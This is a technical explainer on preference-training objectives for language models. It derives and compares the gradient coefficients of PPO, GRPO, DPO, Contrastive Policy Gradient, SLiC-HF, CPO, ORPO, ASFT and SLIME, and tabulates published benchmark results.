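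The optimiser also affects how much the weights slow training. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. When the weights of all the pairs shrink together, this division cancels part of the shrinkage. The weights therefore shift training from learned pairs to unlearned ones more reliably than they stop it.

### The policy gradient in RLHF

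RLHF fits its reward model to the pairs by minimising −log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)). The chat model then learns from the scores of its own new responses. In its simplest form, its update is the policy gradient ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that acts):

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The advantage A is the reward minus a baseline, usually an estimate of the model's average reward on that prompt. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own responses, so subtracting the same baseline from every reward leaves the expected update unchanged while making the estimate from a few samples less noisy. A response that scores below the baseline has a negative advantage, and the update lowers its probability. RLHF therefore also has a negative gradient, although no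 annotator has marked that response as rejected.

RLHF samples responses from the current model, so the size of each update depends on the response's probability. If the three responses in the earlier example had freely adjustable logits, the expected change to each logit would be the response's probability times its advantage. With rewards of 1, −1 and 0, the average reward is −0.1, so the advantages are 1.1, −0.9 and 0.1. The logit changes are +0.11 for the refusal, −0.18 for the scam message and +0.07 for the rest. DPO would change the first two logits by equal and opposite amounts and leave the third unchanged.

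The difference is larger for rare responses. A response with a probability of 0.001 turns up about once in a thousand samples, so the policy gradient barely pushes its probability up or down. This avoids pushing hard against bad answers that are already unlikely, which is when the squeezing effect is worst. But good answers that the model almost never writes also get little reinforcement. DPO can reinforce such an answer as soon as it appears as the chosen response in a pair.

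### Clipping and the KL penalty in PPO and GRPO

Generating responses is expensive, so developers like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the responses come from a slightly outdated model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm most associated with RLHF, corrects for this at each token with the ratio ρ<sub>t</sub> between the token's probability under the current model and its probability under the model that wrote it. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

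$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right)$$

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model generated it. The token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if its advantage is negative. Within those limits, the gradient is ρ<sub>t</sub>A<sub>t</sub>∇log π<sub>θ</sub>. The token's probability can still move past the limits, because updates for other tokens change the shared parameters. The limits are also reset with every new batch, so many small changes can add up to a large one.

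A separate KL penalty limits this longer drift. At each token, PPO for language models commonly subtracts β log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) from the reward. The advantage then reflects both the quality of the response and its distance from the reference model. Estimating the advantage token by token requires a value network, which predicts the reward still to come and is often as large as the chat model. This prediction is difficult because the reward model usually scores only the finished response.

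Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value network. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it for mathematical reasoning. For each question the model writes a group of G responses, and the reward of each is compared with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. When only the final result is scored, every token in a response receives the same advantage. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the rewards are equal and the group gives no training signal.

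GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty directly into the loss. When the model takes only one step per batch, the ratio is one and clipping has no effect. The coefficient on each token's gradient is then

$$\hat{A}_{i} + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$$

where both probabilities are those of the token in question. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04. For a token whose probability has doubled since the start, the second term is −0.02, a slight push back down. For one whose probability has fallen to a tenth, it is +0.36. The downward pull can never exceed 0.04 in size, which is small beside typical advantages, while the upward pull grows without limit as a token disappears. The penalty is thus much better at keeping sampled words alive than at holding back words that have become too common.

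### Sources, weights and limits on drift

Shao and colleagues place these methods in one framework. Each method multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability by a number, which they call the gradient coefficient, and averages the result over responses from some source. For example, rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples a model's answers to training questions and applies SFT only to the correct ones, so its coefficient is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

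The table follows their account but uses the form of DPO derived above, whereas they average DPO's log-ratios over tokens and omit the factor β. The table also adds a last column listing what limits drift. The coefficients for PPO and GRPO assume one update per batch.

| Method | Source of the responses | Coefficient | Limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A stored data set | 1 | None in the loss |
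| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model before this stage of training | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | None in the loss |
| Online rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The current model | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | None in the loss |
| DPO | Stored pairs, ideally written by the reference model | +βσ(−βh) for chosen, −βσ(−βh) for rejected | The weight shrinks as h grows |
| PPO | The current model | A<sub>t</sub> | Clipping, and a KL penalty in the reward |
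| GRPO | The current model | Â plus the KL term | Clipping, and a KL penalty in the loss |

A developer can choose the source of the training responses separately from the coefficients on their gradients, although comparisons between DPO and RLHF often treat the two as a single choice. Running DPO on pairs that the current model has just written changes the source but not the coefficient formula. Online rejection sampling is on-policy, meaning that it trains on the current model's own responses, but it has no negative gradient.

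The KL penalty in RLHF limits drift across whatever the model currently writes, including responses nobody anticipated, whereas DPO computes h only from the two stored responses. If the model moves probability to a third response and leaves the ratio between the stored two unchanged, h and the weight stay the same.

Shao and colleagues tested some of these differences on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, using GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Online rejection sampling matched the offline version early in training and clearly outperformed it later. Both used the same coefficients, so this is good evidence that fresh responses help. The timing fits this explanation, because early in training the current model still writes answers similar to the original model's. GRPO did better than online rejection sampling. The researchers credit its graded positive and negative coefficients, but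 GRPO also used a learned reward model instead of a correctness check and included a KL penalty, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the negative gradient alone.

GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, using about 144,000 training questions with 64 sampled answers each. When the model answered a question many times, its most common answer was right more often than before, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. This is what we would expect from an update that can only reweight responses the model already produces, and Shao and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They suspect this happened partly because they used only questions from the instruction-tuning stage and a simple sampling method, and they plan to try questions from outside that distribution with more advanced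 sampling.

### Testing on-policy sampling against negative gradients

The first comparisons favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. Over 22 runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, even when PPO optimised the classifier's score directly. The researchers also trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise forum posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's in 58 per cent of 272 judgements. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36 per cent of the time and PPO's did so 26 per cent of the time.

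These results show that offline training can compete with RLHF, but they compare complete training methods rather than individual components. PPO's performance also depends heavily on its implementation, and in the dialogue task Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the untuned model. In the sentiment task, the starting model had generated DPO's training pairs, so the data were close to on-policy at the start of training.

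*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares methods by whether they sample from the current model, whether they reuse those samples for several updates, and whether they explicitly lower the probability of some responses. PPO does all three, DPO does only the last, and SFT on the preferred responses does none of them.

They expected the answer to depend on where the best responses lie. In a toy problem, a response consisted of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the reward was highest either for responses that the starting model seldom wrote or for those it usually wrote. They then built language-model versions with simple rewards based on length:

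- *Min Length* rewards the shortest possible response, which the starting model is unlikely to write.
- *Mode Length* rewards responses close to the data set's average length of 203, which are already common.
- *Skew Length* also rewards short responses, but the preference data are distorted. The experimenters cut 95 per cent of the responses short and drew only 5 per cent normally from the starting model.

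To vary how on-policy PPO was, they collected batches of 64, 128, 192 or 256 responses but always updated the model on 64 at a time. With a batch of 64, every update used fresh responses, whereas with 256, the last of the four updates used responses generated three updates earlier. Smaller batches led to shorter responses and faster learning under *Min Length*, and the differences were larger under *Skew Length*. Batch size made almost no difference under *Mode Length*. Two other algorithms showed broadly the same pattern, though some runs were unstable.

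This result is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which the policy gradient barely affects rare responses, because length can change gradually. A model that usually writes 200 words will sometimes write 180, and reinforcing those responses makes 160-word responses more likely in the next batch. On-policy sampling can move a model to responses far from its usual ones in this way if the intermediate responses earn increasing rewards. It can't teach a refusal this way if the model never produces one and no partial refusal scores better than full compliance.

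Reusing samples was less harmful than using stale ones. Eight updates on each PPO batch worked about as well as one, probably because clipping discards tokens whose probabilities have moved too far. A method that applied SFT to the best of several sampled responses, without clipping, improved with two updates per batch but did worse with many more.

To study the effect of negative gradients, Tajwar and colleagues compare DPO and IPO with offline methods that only raise the probability of good responses. Overall, they find that on-policy sampling and negative gradients each tend to outperform purely supervised offline training, that they help most when good responses are unlikely under the starting model, and that combining them helps further. They explain this by the difference between covering and seeking the modes, or peaks, of a distribution. Maximum-likelihood training spreads probability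 over all the good responses in the data, while methods that use on-policy sampling or negative gradients can quickly concentrate it on a few of them, taking probability from the bad ones.

The finding that the benefit depends on the starting model is more useful than any overall ranking. It implies SFT may be enough for prompts the model already tends to refuse, and a negative gradient should matter more where the model usually complies. The size of the benefit transfers less well, because the synthetic tasks reward only length and the realistic test of on-policy sampling used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with an automated reward model instead of people.

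### An update that belongs to both families

The line between preference optimisation and reinforcement learning is thinner than such classifications suggest. Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, propose an update for pairs of responses that carry numerical scores. Its coefficients on the better and the worse response are

$$a = b = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - \beta h$$

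The RLHF weight starts at the difference in reward, shrinks as h grows, and reaches zero when h equals that difference divided by β. Beyond this point the weight is negative, and the update reduces h. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.1, the weight reaches zero at h = 10. The formula for π* gives the same value of h, so a pair stops contributing when the model has separated the two responses by the right amount. DPO's weight, by contrast, stays positive for any finite h.

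With certain choices of data and reward, this update becomes a known method. If both responses come from the current model, its expected value is twice the ordinary policy gradient. With two samples, it matches REINFORCE leave-one-out, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses each response's reward as the baseline for the other, so the worse sample serves as the rejected response. If the better response instead always receives a reward of ¼ and the worse −¼, the update becomes the gradient of identity preference optimisation (IPO). Its coefficient is ½ − βh, which reaches zero at h = 5 when β is 0.1, regardless of the real difference in quality.

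On stored data, the comparison within each pair reduces noise and also affects the result of training. An ordinary policy gradient can use almost any baseline because the term it adds averages to zero over the model's own responses. That term generally does not average to zero over responses from another source, so a badly chosen baseline changes the result. Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that subtracting the reward of an independently drawn response leads to the correct optimum, provided the data sources and the reference model can all produce the same responses.

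One experiment compared four methods on a problem with three possible responses, whose rewards were 2.5, 2 and 1. The reference model chose evenly among them and β was 0.5, so the optimal probabilities were about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The training data consisted of 10,000 pairs, in which the worst response made up about 80 per cent of the responses. An ordinary policy gradient without a baseline made the model worse. All the rewards were positive, so the update tended to reinforce whatever appeared in the data, which was mostly the worst response. Subtracting the model's average reward helped but led to the wrong final probabilities. IPO also settled on a biased solution, because it used only which response won each comparison. Contrastive Policy Gradient reached the optimum.

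The experiment confirms the algebra when each option has its own adjustable probability. A language model's responses share parameters, and a data set covers at most a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the proof's condition on the data can hold approximately at best.

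## Objectives that add the rejected response to supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on chosen responses can make rejected responses more likely too. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones, and sometimes overtook it. Both responses answer the same prompt in similar language, so much of what the model learns from one also fits the other. DPO separates the two but allows likelihood displacement, so several objectives add a term contrasting the two responses to the SFT loss.

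The SFT part of such a loss is an anchor term because it keeps the absolute probability of the chosen response from falling. In the general form of the update, an anchor with weight λ adds λ to a and leaves b unchanged. If the contrastive part has equal coefficients, a then exceeds b by λ, and the update slightly lowers the logits of all other tokens, as SFT does. Once the contrastive gradient has faded, only SFT on the chosen response remains.

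### SLiC-HF

An early objective of this kind came from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, which adapts sequence likelihood calibration to human feedback. If m is the margin log π<sub>θ</sub>(y+ | x) − log π<sub>θ</sub>(y− | x), the loss is

$$L_{\text{SLiC-HF}} = \max(0,\; \delta - m) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The first part is a hinge loss, which gives a = b = 1 while m is below δ. Both coefficients drop to zero once m reaches δ, whereas DPO's weight fades gradually. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so the hinge loss contributes no gradient once the chosen response is about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one.

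The likelihood term still applies after that. Its target y<sub>ref</sub> is either the reference answer from the SFT data or the best of several answers sampled from the model, so it doesn't have to be the pair's chosen response. The likelihood term belongs to the third term of the general form, with c = λ. It keeps the model close to its starting point, so SLiC-HF doesn't need a second copy of the weights as a reference model.

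Zhao and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using T5-Large (770 million parameters). The training data included 64,000 human judgements of summaries by other models. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model, trained on the same judgements, then compared the new summaries with human-written ones.

| Training after the first round of SFT | Summaries preferred to the human-written ones |
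|---|---|
| None | 45.0% |
| More SFT, on the summaries that people preferred | 51.7% |
| More SFT, on the best of eight samples from the model | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF on the human-labelled pairs | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF on ranked pairs of the model's own samples | 85.5–86.2% |

The third and fifth rows are the fairest comparison, because the same ranking model sorted eight samples per post for both. SFT trained only on the best sample, while SLiC-HF also used the rejected ones. The ranking model also scored the results, but human raters agreed with it. They compared summaries of 100 posts and chose the SLiC-HF version as the best 73 per cent of the time and the version from continued SFT 5 per cent of the time. The SLiC-HF summaries were about a third longer, but they were still preferred among summaries of similar length. Training directly on the human-labelled pairs was less stable. The summaries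 kept getting longer, and the researchers had to use the ranking model to choose a checkpoint.

*Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (2023) also compared SLiC and DPO with continued SFT, using pairs built from the outputs of stronger and weaker models. DPO still clearly improved the model after further SFT had stopped helping.

### CPO and DPO with an anchor

DPO needs the reference model's log-probabilities for every pair. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, replace the reference model with a uniform distribution, which gives both responses the same probability and therefore cancels. They then add an anchor:

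$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m) - \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

$$a = 1 + \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m), \qquad b = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

As the margin grows, b approaches zero and a approaches one, so CPO approaches SFT on the chosen response. Xu and colleagues justify omitting the reference model by proving that their contrast loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on a DPO loss whose reference model already matches the preferred data. DPO normally uses the starting model as its reference, so the proof does not show that the two losses train a model in the same way.

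CPO and SLiC-HF can behave differently from DPO when the two responses have different lengths. Suppose a model assigns a 40-token refusal a log-probability of −20 and a 200-token scam message a log-probability of −150. The margin is already 130, although the average log-probabilities per token are close, at −0.5 and −0.75. With β = 0.1, CPO's b is then less than a millionth, and a SLiC-HF hinge with δ = 1 is inactive, so for this pair both methods reduce to training on good text alone. DPO starts at h = 0 regardless of length, so its contrast is still active.

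Xu and colleagues designed CPO for machine translation, where the problem matters less because two translations of a sentence have similar lengths. They trained ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, on about 22,000 pairs. For most source sentences, two automatic quality models scored three translations, one each by a human, GPT-4 and ALMA. The highest-scoring translation became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. The table gives average scores from one of the quality models, KIWI-XXL.

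| Training | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA before this stage | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |

In translation from English, SFT and DPO both did slightly worse than the starting model, and only CPO improved on it. Into English, SFT accounted for about half of the improvement. KIWI-XXL had helped choose the training pairs, but training with a different quality model gave similar results, and four bilingual raters also preferred CPO's Chinese-to-English translations, by 5.16 to 4.86 on a scale from 0 to 6. DPO ran only at its default β of 0.1, which may partly explain its poor result. Adding the likelihood term to DPO also improved it considerably, which suggests that this term mattered more than the absence of a reference model.

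Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tested that combination on reasoning. Their loss keeps the reference model and averages the anchor over the n+ tokens of the chosen response:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{n_+}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x), \qquad a = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h) + \frac{\alpha}{n_+}, \qquad b = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

With their settings of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the anchor adds 0.005 to a for a 200-token solution, a tenth of DPO's starting weight. By h = 50, DPO's weight has fallen to 0.0007 and the anchor is seven times as large. The anchor therefore has little influence while the model is learning to tell the responses apart, but outweighs DPO's term afterwards.

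Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not, up to ten pairs per problem. The untrained model solved 55.6 per cent of the test problems. After one round of training, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| SFT on the data set's own solutions | 63.5% |
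| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the anchor | 73.1% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO with the anchor | 73.1% |

The model in the fourth row had also trained on the chosen solutions, but before the contrast instead of during it. This earlier SFT stage did not replace the anchor, and adding it made no difference when the anchor was used. The log-probability of the chosen solutions rose during training with the anchor and fell without it, although the margin widened in both cases. Three more rounds, each using new pairs sampled from the improved model, raised accuracy to 78.0, 81.1 and 81.6 per cent.

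Other developers adopted the term. *AIPO* (2024), a method for repeated rounds of preference training, credits it to Pang and colleagues and to the report on Meta's Llama 3 models. In AIPO's experiments, a variant of DPO improved on its benchmark while both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely, so a falling log-probability is not a reliable sign of damage.

### Deriving ORPO

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds the rejected response to SFT without a reference model and without CPO's dependence on length. Like ExMATE, it uses the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities:

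$$P(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

Here n is the number of tokens. In the example above, P is about 0.61 for the refusal and 0.47 for the scam message, so the difference in length no longer dominates. The loss adds a contrast of the two odds to ordinary SFT:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P^+ - \lambda \log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \log \frac{\text{odds}(y^+ \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y^- \mid x)}$$

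To find the coefficients, write the log-odds as log P − log(1 − P). The gradient of log(1 − P) is −∇P/(1 − P), and ∇P equals P∇log P, so

$$\nabla_\theta \log \text{odds} = \nabla_\theta \log P + \frac{P}{1-P}\,\nabla_\theta \log P = \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P}{1-P}$$

The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). A gradient step on the whole loss therefore moves the parameters in the direction

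$$\left[1 + \frac{\lambda\,\sigma(-u)}{1-P^+}\right]\nabla_\theta \log P^+ \;-\; \frac{\lambda\,\sigma(-u)}{1-P^-}\,\nabla_\theta \log P^-$$

The expressions in front of the gradients are a and b, apart from the factor 1/n that comes from averaging. The weight σ(−u) equals 1/(1 + odds ratio), so it shrinks as the odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one. Hong and colleagues print the contrast part with its overall sign reversed, which matters only to someone who copies the formula. The factor 1/(1 − P) rises from 1.1 when P is 0.1 to 10 when P is 0.9, so it amplifies the gradient of likely responses more, although they describe it as amplifying the gradient of unlikely ones.

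The table shows the coefficients for λ = 0.1, the value that Hong and colleagues used to train Mistral 7B.

| P+ | P− | σ(−u) | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 1.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 1.03 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

For most pairs, this is SFT with a light push against the rejected response. When P− is small, b is roughly λP−(1 − P+)/P+, so the push approaches zero as the rejected response becomes unlikely. The same happens in unlikelihood training and ExMATE.

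Hong and colleagues varied λ on Mistral 7B. With λ = 0.1, the chosen and rejected responses stayed close in probability, and the rejected ones did not become less likely. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely, so an anchor reduces the risk of a drop in the chosen response's probability but does not rule it out. The model trained with λ = 1.0 did worse than the one trained with 0.1 on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics and reasoning, but better on open-ended ones, such as role-play.

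The main results for ORPO come from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, won 6.4 per cent of comparisons after training with ORPO and 0.8 per cent after training with SFT and DPO. Mistral 7B won 11.3 per cent with ORPO, or 12.2 per cent when trained on a cleaned version of the data. Zephyr, a chat model built from Mistral 7B with SFT and DPO, won 11.0 per cent. The standard errors are nearly one point, so these three results are about level.

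Results on smaller models were mixed. When a reward model compared answers to HH-RLHF prompts, ORPO beat DPO in 42 per cent of cases at 125 million parameters, 49 per cent at 350 million and 71 per cent at 1.3 billion. The set-up also favoured ORPO, because DPO was trained with only one β and one learning rate. On Llama 2, DPO produced text that the benchmark could not score. Pang and colleagues trained a larger Llama 2 model with DPO without this problem, so the failure probably reflects the settings more than the method.

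### ASFT

Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) uses the same odds but treats each response separately. Its loss contains log σ of the chosen response's log-odds and log σ of minus the rejected response's. As Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, point out, these equal log P+ and log(1 − P−), so the loss simplifies to

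$$L_{\text{ASFT}} = -(1+\lambda)\log P^+ - \lambda \log(1 - P^-)$$

ASFT combines SFT with unlikelihood training on the whole response, and it needs no reference model. The coefficients are a = 1 + λ for the chosen response and b = λP−/(1 − P−) for the rejected one, where P− is the probability of the rejected response, averaged over tokens. The averaging keeps b from vanishing on long responses. As the rejected response becomes unlikely, b goes to zero while a stays constant.

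The ORPO contrast differs from ASFT's by a single term:

$$-\log \sigma(u) = -\log P^+ - \log(1-P^-) + \log\left[P^+(1-P^-) + P^-(1-P^+)\right]$$

If P+ and P− were the probabilities of two independent events, the last bracket would be the probability that exactly one of them happens. ORPO therefore measures how likely the chosen event is to be that one, and its contrast term has little effect once the odds ratio is large enough. ASFT keeps raising P+ even when the probabilities of the two responses are far apart. DOOR, a method for training refusals, also combines SFT on a good response with a term that penalizes a bad one.

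### Training in one stage or two

Hong and colleagues present ORPO as a replacement for the usual sequence of SFT followed by preference training. The developer trains a pretrained model once, on pairs alone, and keeps one model in memory instead of two. Each pair requires two forward passes (runs of the model over a text), compared with four in DPO, which also runs the reference model on both responses. The saving shrinks if a developer using DPO calculates the reference log-probabilities once and stores them.

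DPO depends heavily on the SFT stage. Hong and colleagues cite the Zephyr developers, among others, as finding that even methods without reinforcement learning need an SFT model to reach good results. DPO's equal coefficients on the chosen and rejected responses may explain why. Both responses follow the chat template and end with the marker that closes the assistant's turn. DPO raises the probability of this formatting in the chosen response and lowers it in the rejected one, so a model that has never seen the template gets little net signal to adopt it. An anchor provides that signal, which allows ORPO to start from a pretrained model.

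Gorbatovski and colleagues compared one-stage and two-stage training by training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a set of prompts each with several rated responses. They tried several learning rates for each arrangement. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Arrangement | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, from the pretrained model, with the anchor | 14.8% | 14.5% |
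| After a separate SFT stage, with the anchor | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| After a separate SFT stage, without the anchor | 24.1% | 16.4% |

SFT alone scored 6.7 per cent, and SFT followed by DPO scored 23.4 per cent. Moving the SFT loss into its own stage therefore brought ORPO level with DPO, but sacrificed the simplicity that made ORPO attractive. One-stage training did best with λ = 1, the highest value tested, so a larger weight on the contrast might have narrowed the gap with two-stage training.

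The coefficients may explain ASFT's smaller gain. Without the SFT term, ORPO's a shrinks along with b. ASFT's contrast already contains −log P+, so removing the separate SFT term only reduces a from 1 + λ to λ, and the model still imitates the chosen responses.

These results seem to contradict those of Pang and colleagues, whose anchor raised accuracy by 11 points, but the setups differed. Their anchor started at about a tenth of the strength of the contrast, while ORPO's SFT term outweighs its contrast for typical pairs. They also anchored the model to its own correct solutions, whereas UltraFeedback contains other models' answers, and a judge may prefer a response that is better than a close imitation of those answers. Together, the two studies support a weak anchor, especially where a program can confirm that the chosen response is right.

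A separate SFT stage can also be short. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data from 1 to 100 per cent of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, before applying each preference method. With about 10 per cent of the conversations, the methods reached at least 95 per cent of the score they achieved with the full set.

### SLIME

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, add protection for the rejected response as well. A rejected answer usually contains correct grammar and often some correct reasoning, which a strong negative gradient might damage. Their loss has three terms, based on average log-probabilities per token:

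$$L_{\text{SLIME}} = -\lambda_w \log P^+ \;+\; \lambda_l\,\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{t}\text{softplus}\left(-\log \pi_t - \delta\right)^{p} \;+\; \lambda_d\,\max(0,\, m_h - \Delta)\;\sigma\left(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s)\right)$$

The first term is an anchor, with λ<sub>w</sub> = 0.1.

The second term, a stabiliser, penalises low token probabilities in the rejected response. π<sub>t</sub> is the probability of the rejected token at position t, and softplus(v) = log(1 + e<sup>v</sup>) is a smooth version of max(0, v). With δ = 1.25, the penalty starts to grow quickly when a token's probability drops below about 0.29. The exponent p is 2.5 and λ<sub>l</sub> is 0.1.

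The third term is the contrast, where Δ = log P+ − log P−. It multiplies a hinge, which reaches zero at m<sub>h</sub> = 1.5, by a sigmoid that weakens the push as Δ passes m<sub>s</sub> = 1. The sigmoid's steepness κ is 2.5, and λ<sub>d</sub> is 1. Differentiating the product gives the weight

$$g = \lambda_d\left[v + \kappa\,(m_h - \Delta)\,v(1-v)\right], \qquad v = \sigma(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s))$$

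This is 1.19 when Δ = 0, 0.81 when Δ = 1, 0.22 just below Δ = 1.5, and zero from 1.5 onward. At Δ = 1.5, the chosen tokens are on average about 4.5 times as probable as the rejected ones, a much wider gap than SLiC-HF requires in a long response.

The coefficients are a = λ<sub>w</sub> + g for the chosen response and b = g − s<sub>t</sub> for each rejected token, where s<sub>t</sub> is the strength of the stabiliser at that token. With the settings above, s<sub>t</sub> is 0.03 for a token with a probability of 0.5, 0.29 at 0.1 and 1.51 at 0.01. At Δ = 0, b is therefore negative for tokens with a probability below about 0.016, and the update makes them more likely. This means SLIME does not fit the general form, in which b is never negative. Once Δ passes 1.5, only the anchor and the stabiliser remain, and both responses become more likely until the contrast term becomes active again.

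Afanasyev and Iov compared SLIME with DPO and SimPO, which contrasts average log-probabilities without a reference model and subtracts a target margin γ. They fine-tuned three models on a third of UltraFeedback and used the rest for preference training. On MT-Bench, a language-model judge grades answers to two-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10. On Arena-Hard, the judge compares answers to difficult user requests with those of a baseline model.

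| Training | Llama 3.2 3B: MT-Bench / Arena-Hard | Qwen3 4B: MT-Bench / Arena-Hard | Gemma 3 4B: MT-Bench / Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.56 / 7.5% | 5.40 / 32.1% | 4.71 / 7.6% |
| DPO | 4.92 / 11.1% | 5.30 / 39.0% | 5.15 / 11.8% |
| SimPO | 4.22 / 7.6% | 5.72 / 25.8% | 5.03 / 0.7% |
| SLIME | 5.49 / 9.7% | 5.93 / 39.8% | 6.15 / 13.1% |

SLIME had the best MT-Bench score on every model. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored higher than SLIME on Llama, and SLIME's leads over DPO on the other two models were within the margin of error. Qwen3 had scored 5.95 on MT-Bench before SFT, so SLIME only restored the points it had lost during SFT.

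Removing the anchor from the Gemma run reduced the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, while removing the stabiliser, the newer part of the method, reduced it only to 5.74. The anchor therefore contributes more to the result. But the scores are noisy. Raising the exponent p from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.5 gave uneven scores of 5.70, 5.86, 5.76, 6.15 and 5.66, the highest of which came from the published setting of 2.5. DPO and SimPO were each run at one fixed setting, and SimPO's drop to 0.7 per cent on Gemma looks like a failed run. None of the tests involved harmful requests, where the stabiliser has an obvious drawback because it protects the unlikely words of a harmful answer as readily as its grammar.

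### Comparisons that tune every method

Most of these objectives look best in the papers that introduced them, but those papers often tried only one setting for each competing method, which can make the comparison misleading. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave eight methods the same SFT starting point and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They removed the SFT terms from ORPO and ASFT and added a β to both. Adding β alone raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43 points and ORPO's by 7.

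After tuning, seven of the eight methods won between 90 and 93 per cent of comparisons on the summaries, and ASFT won 87 per cent. Differences appeared on a harder task, Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, where SFT alone scored 2.6 per cent:

| Pairwise methods | Arena-Hard | Pointwise methods | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| ORPO without its SFT term | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
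| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT without its SFT term | 13.5% |

The loss of a pairwise method depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while pointwise methods also set a target for each score. All four pairwise methods outperformed all four pointwise ones, which would have a 1 in 70 chance of happening if the ranking were random. Many of the differences within each group are smaller than the uncertainty of about two points. Mistral 7B showed the same split between the groups, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed no clear split.

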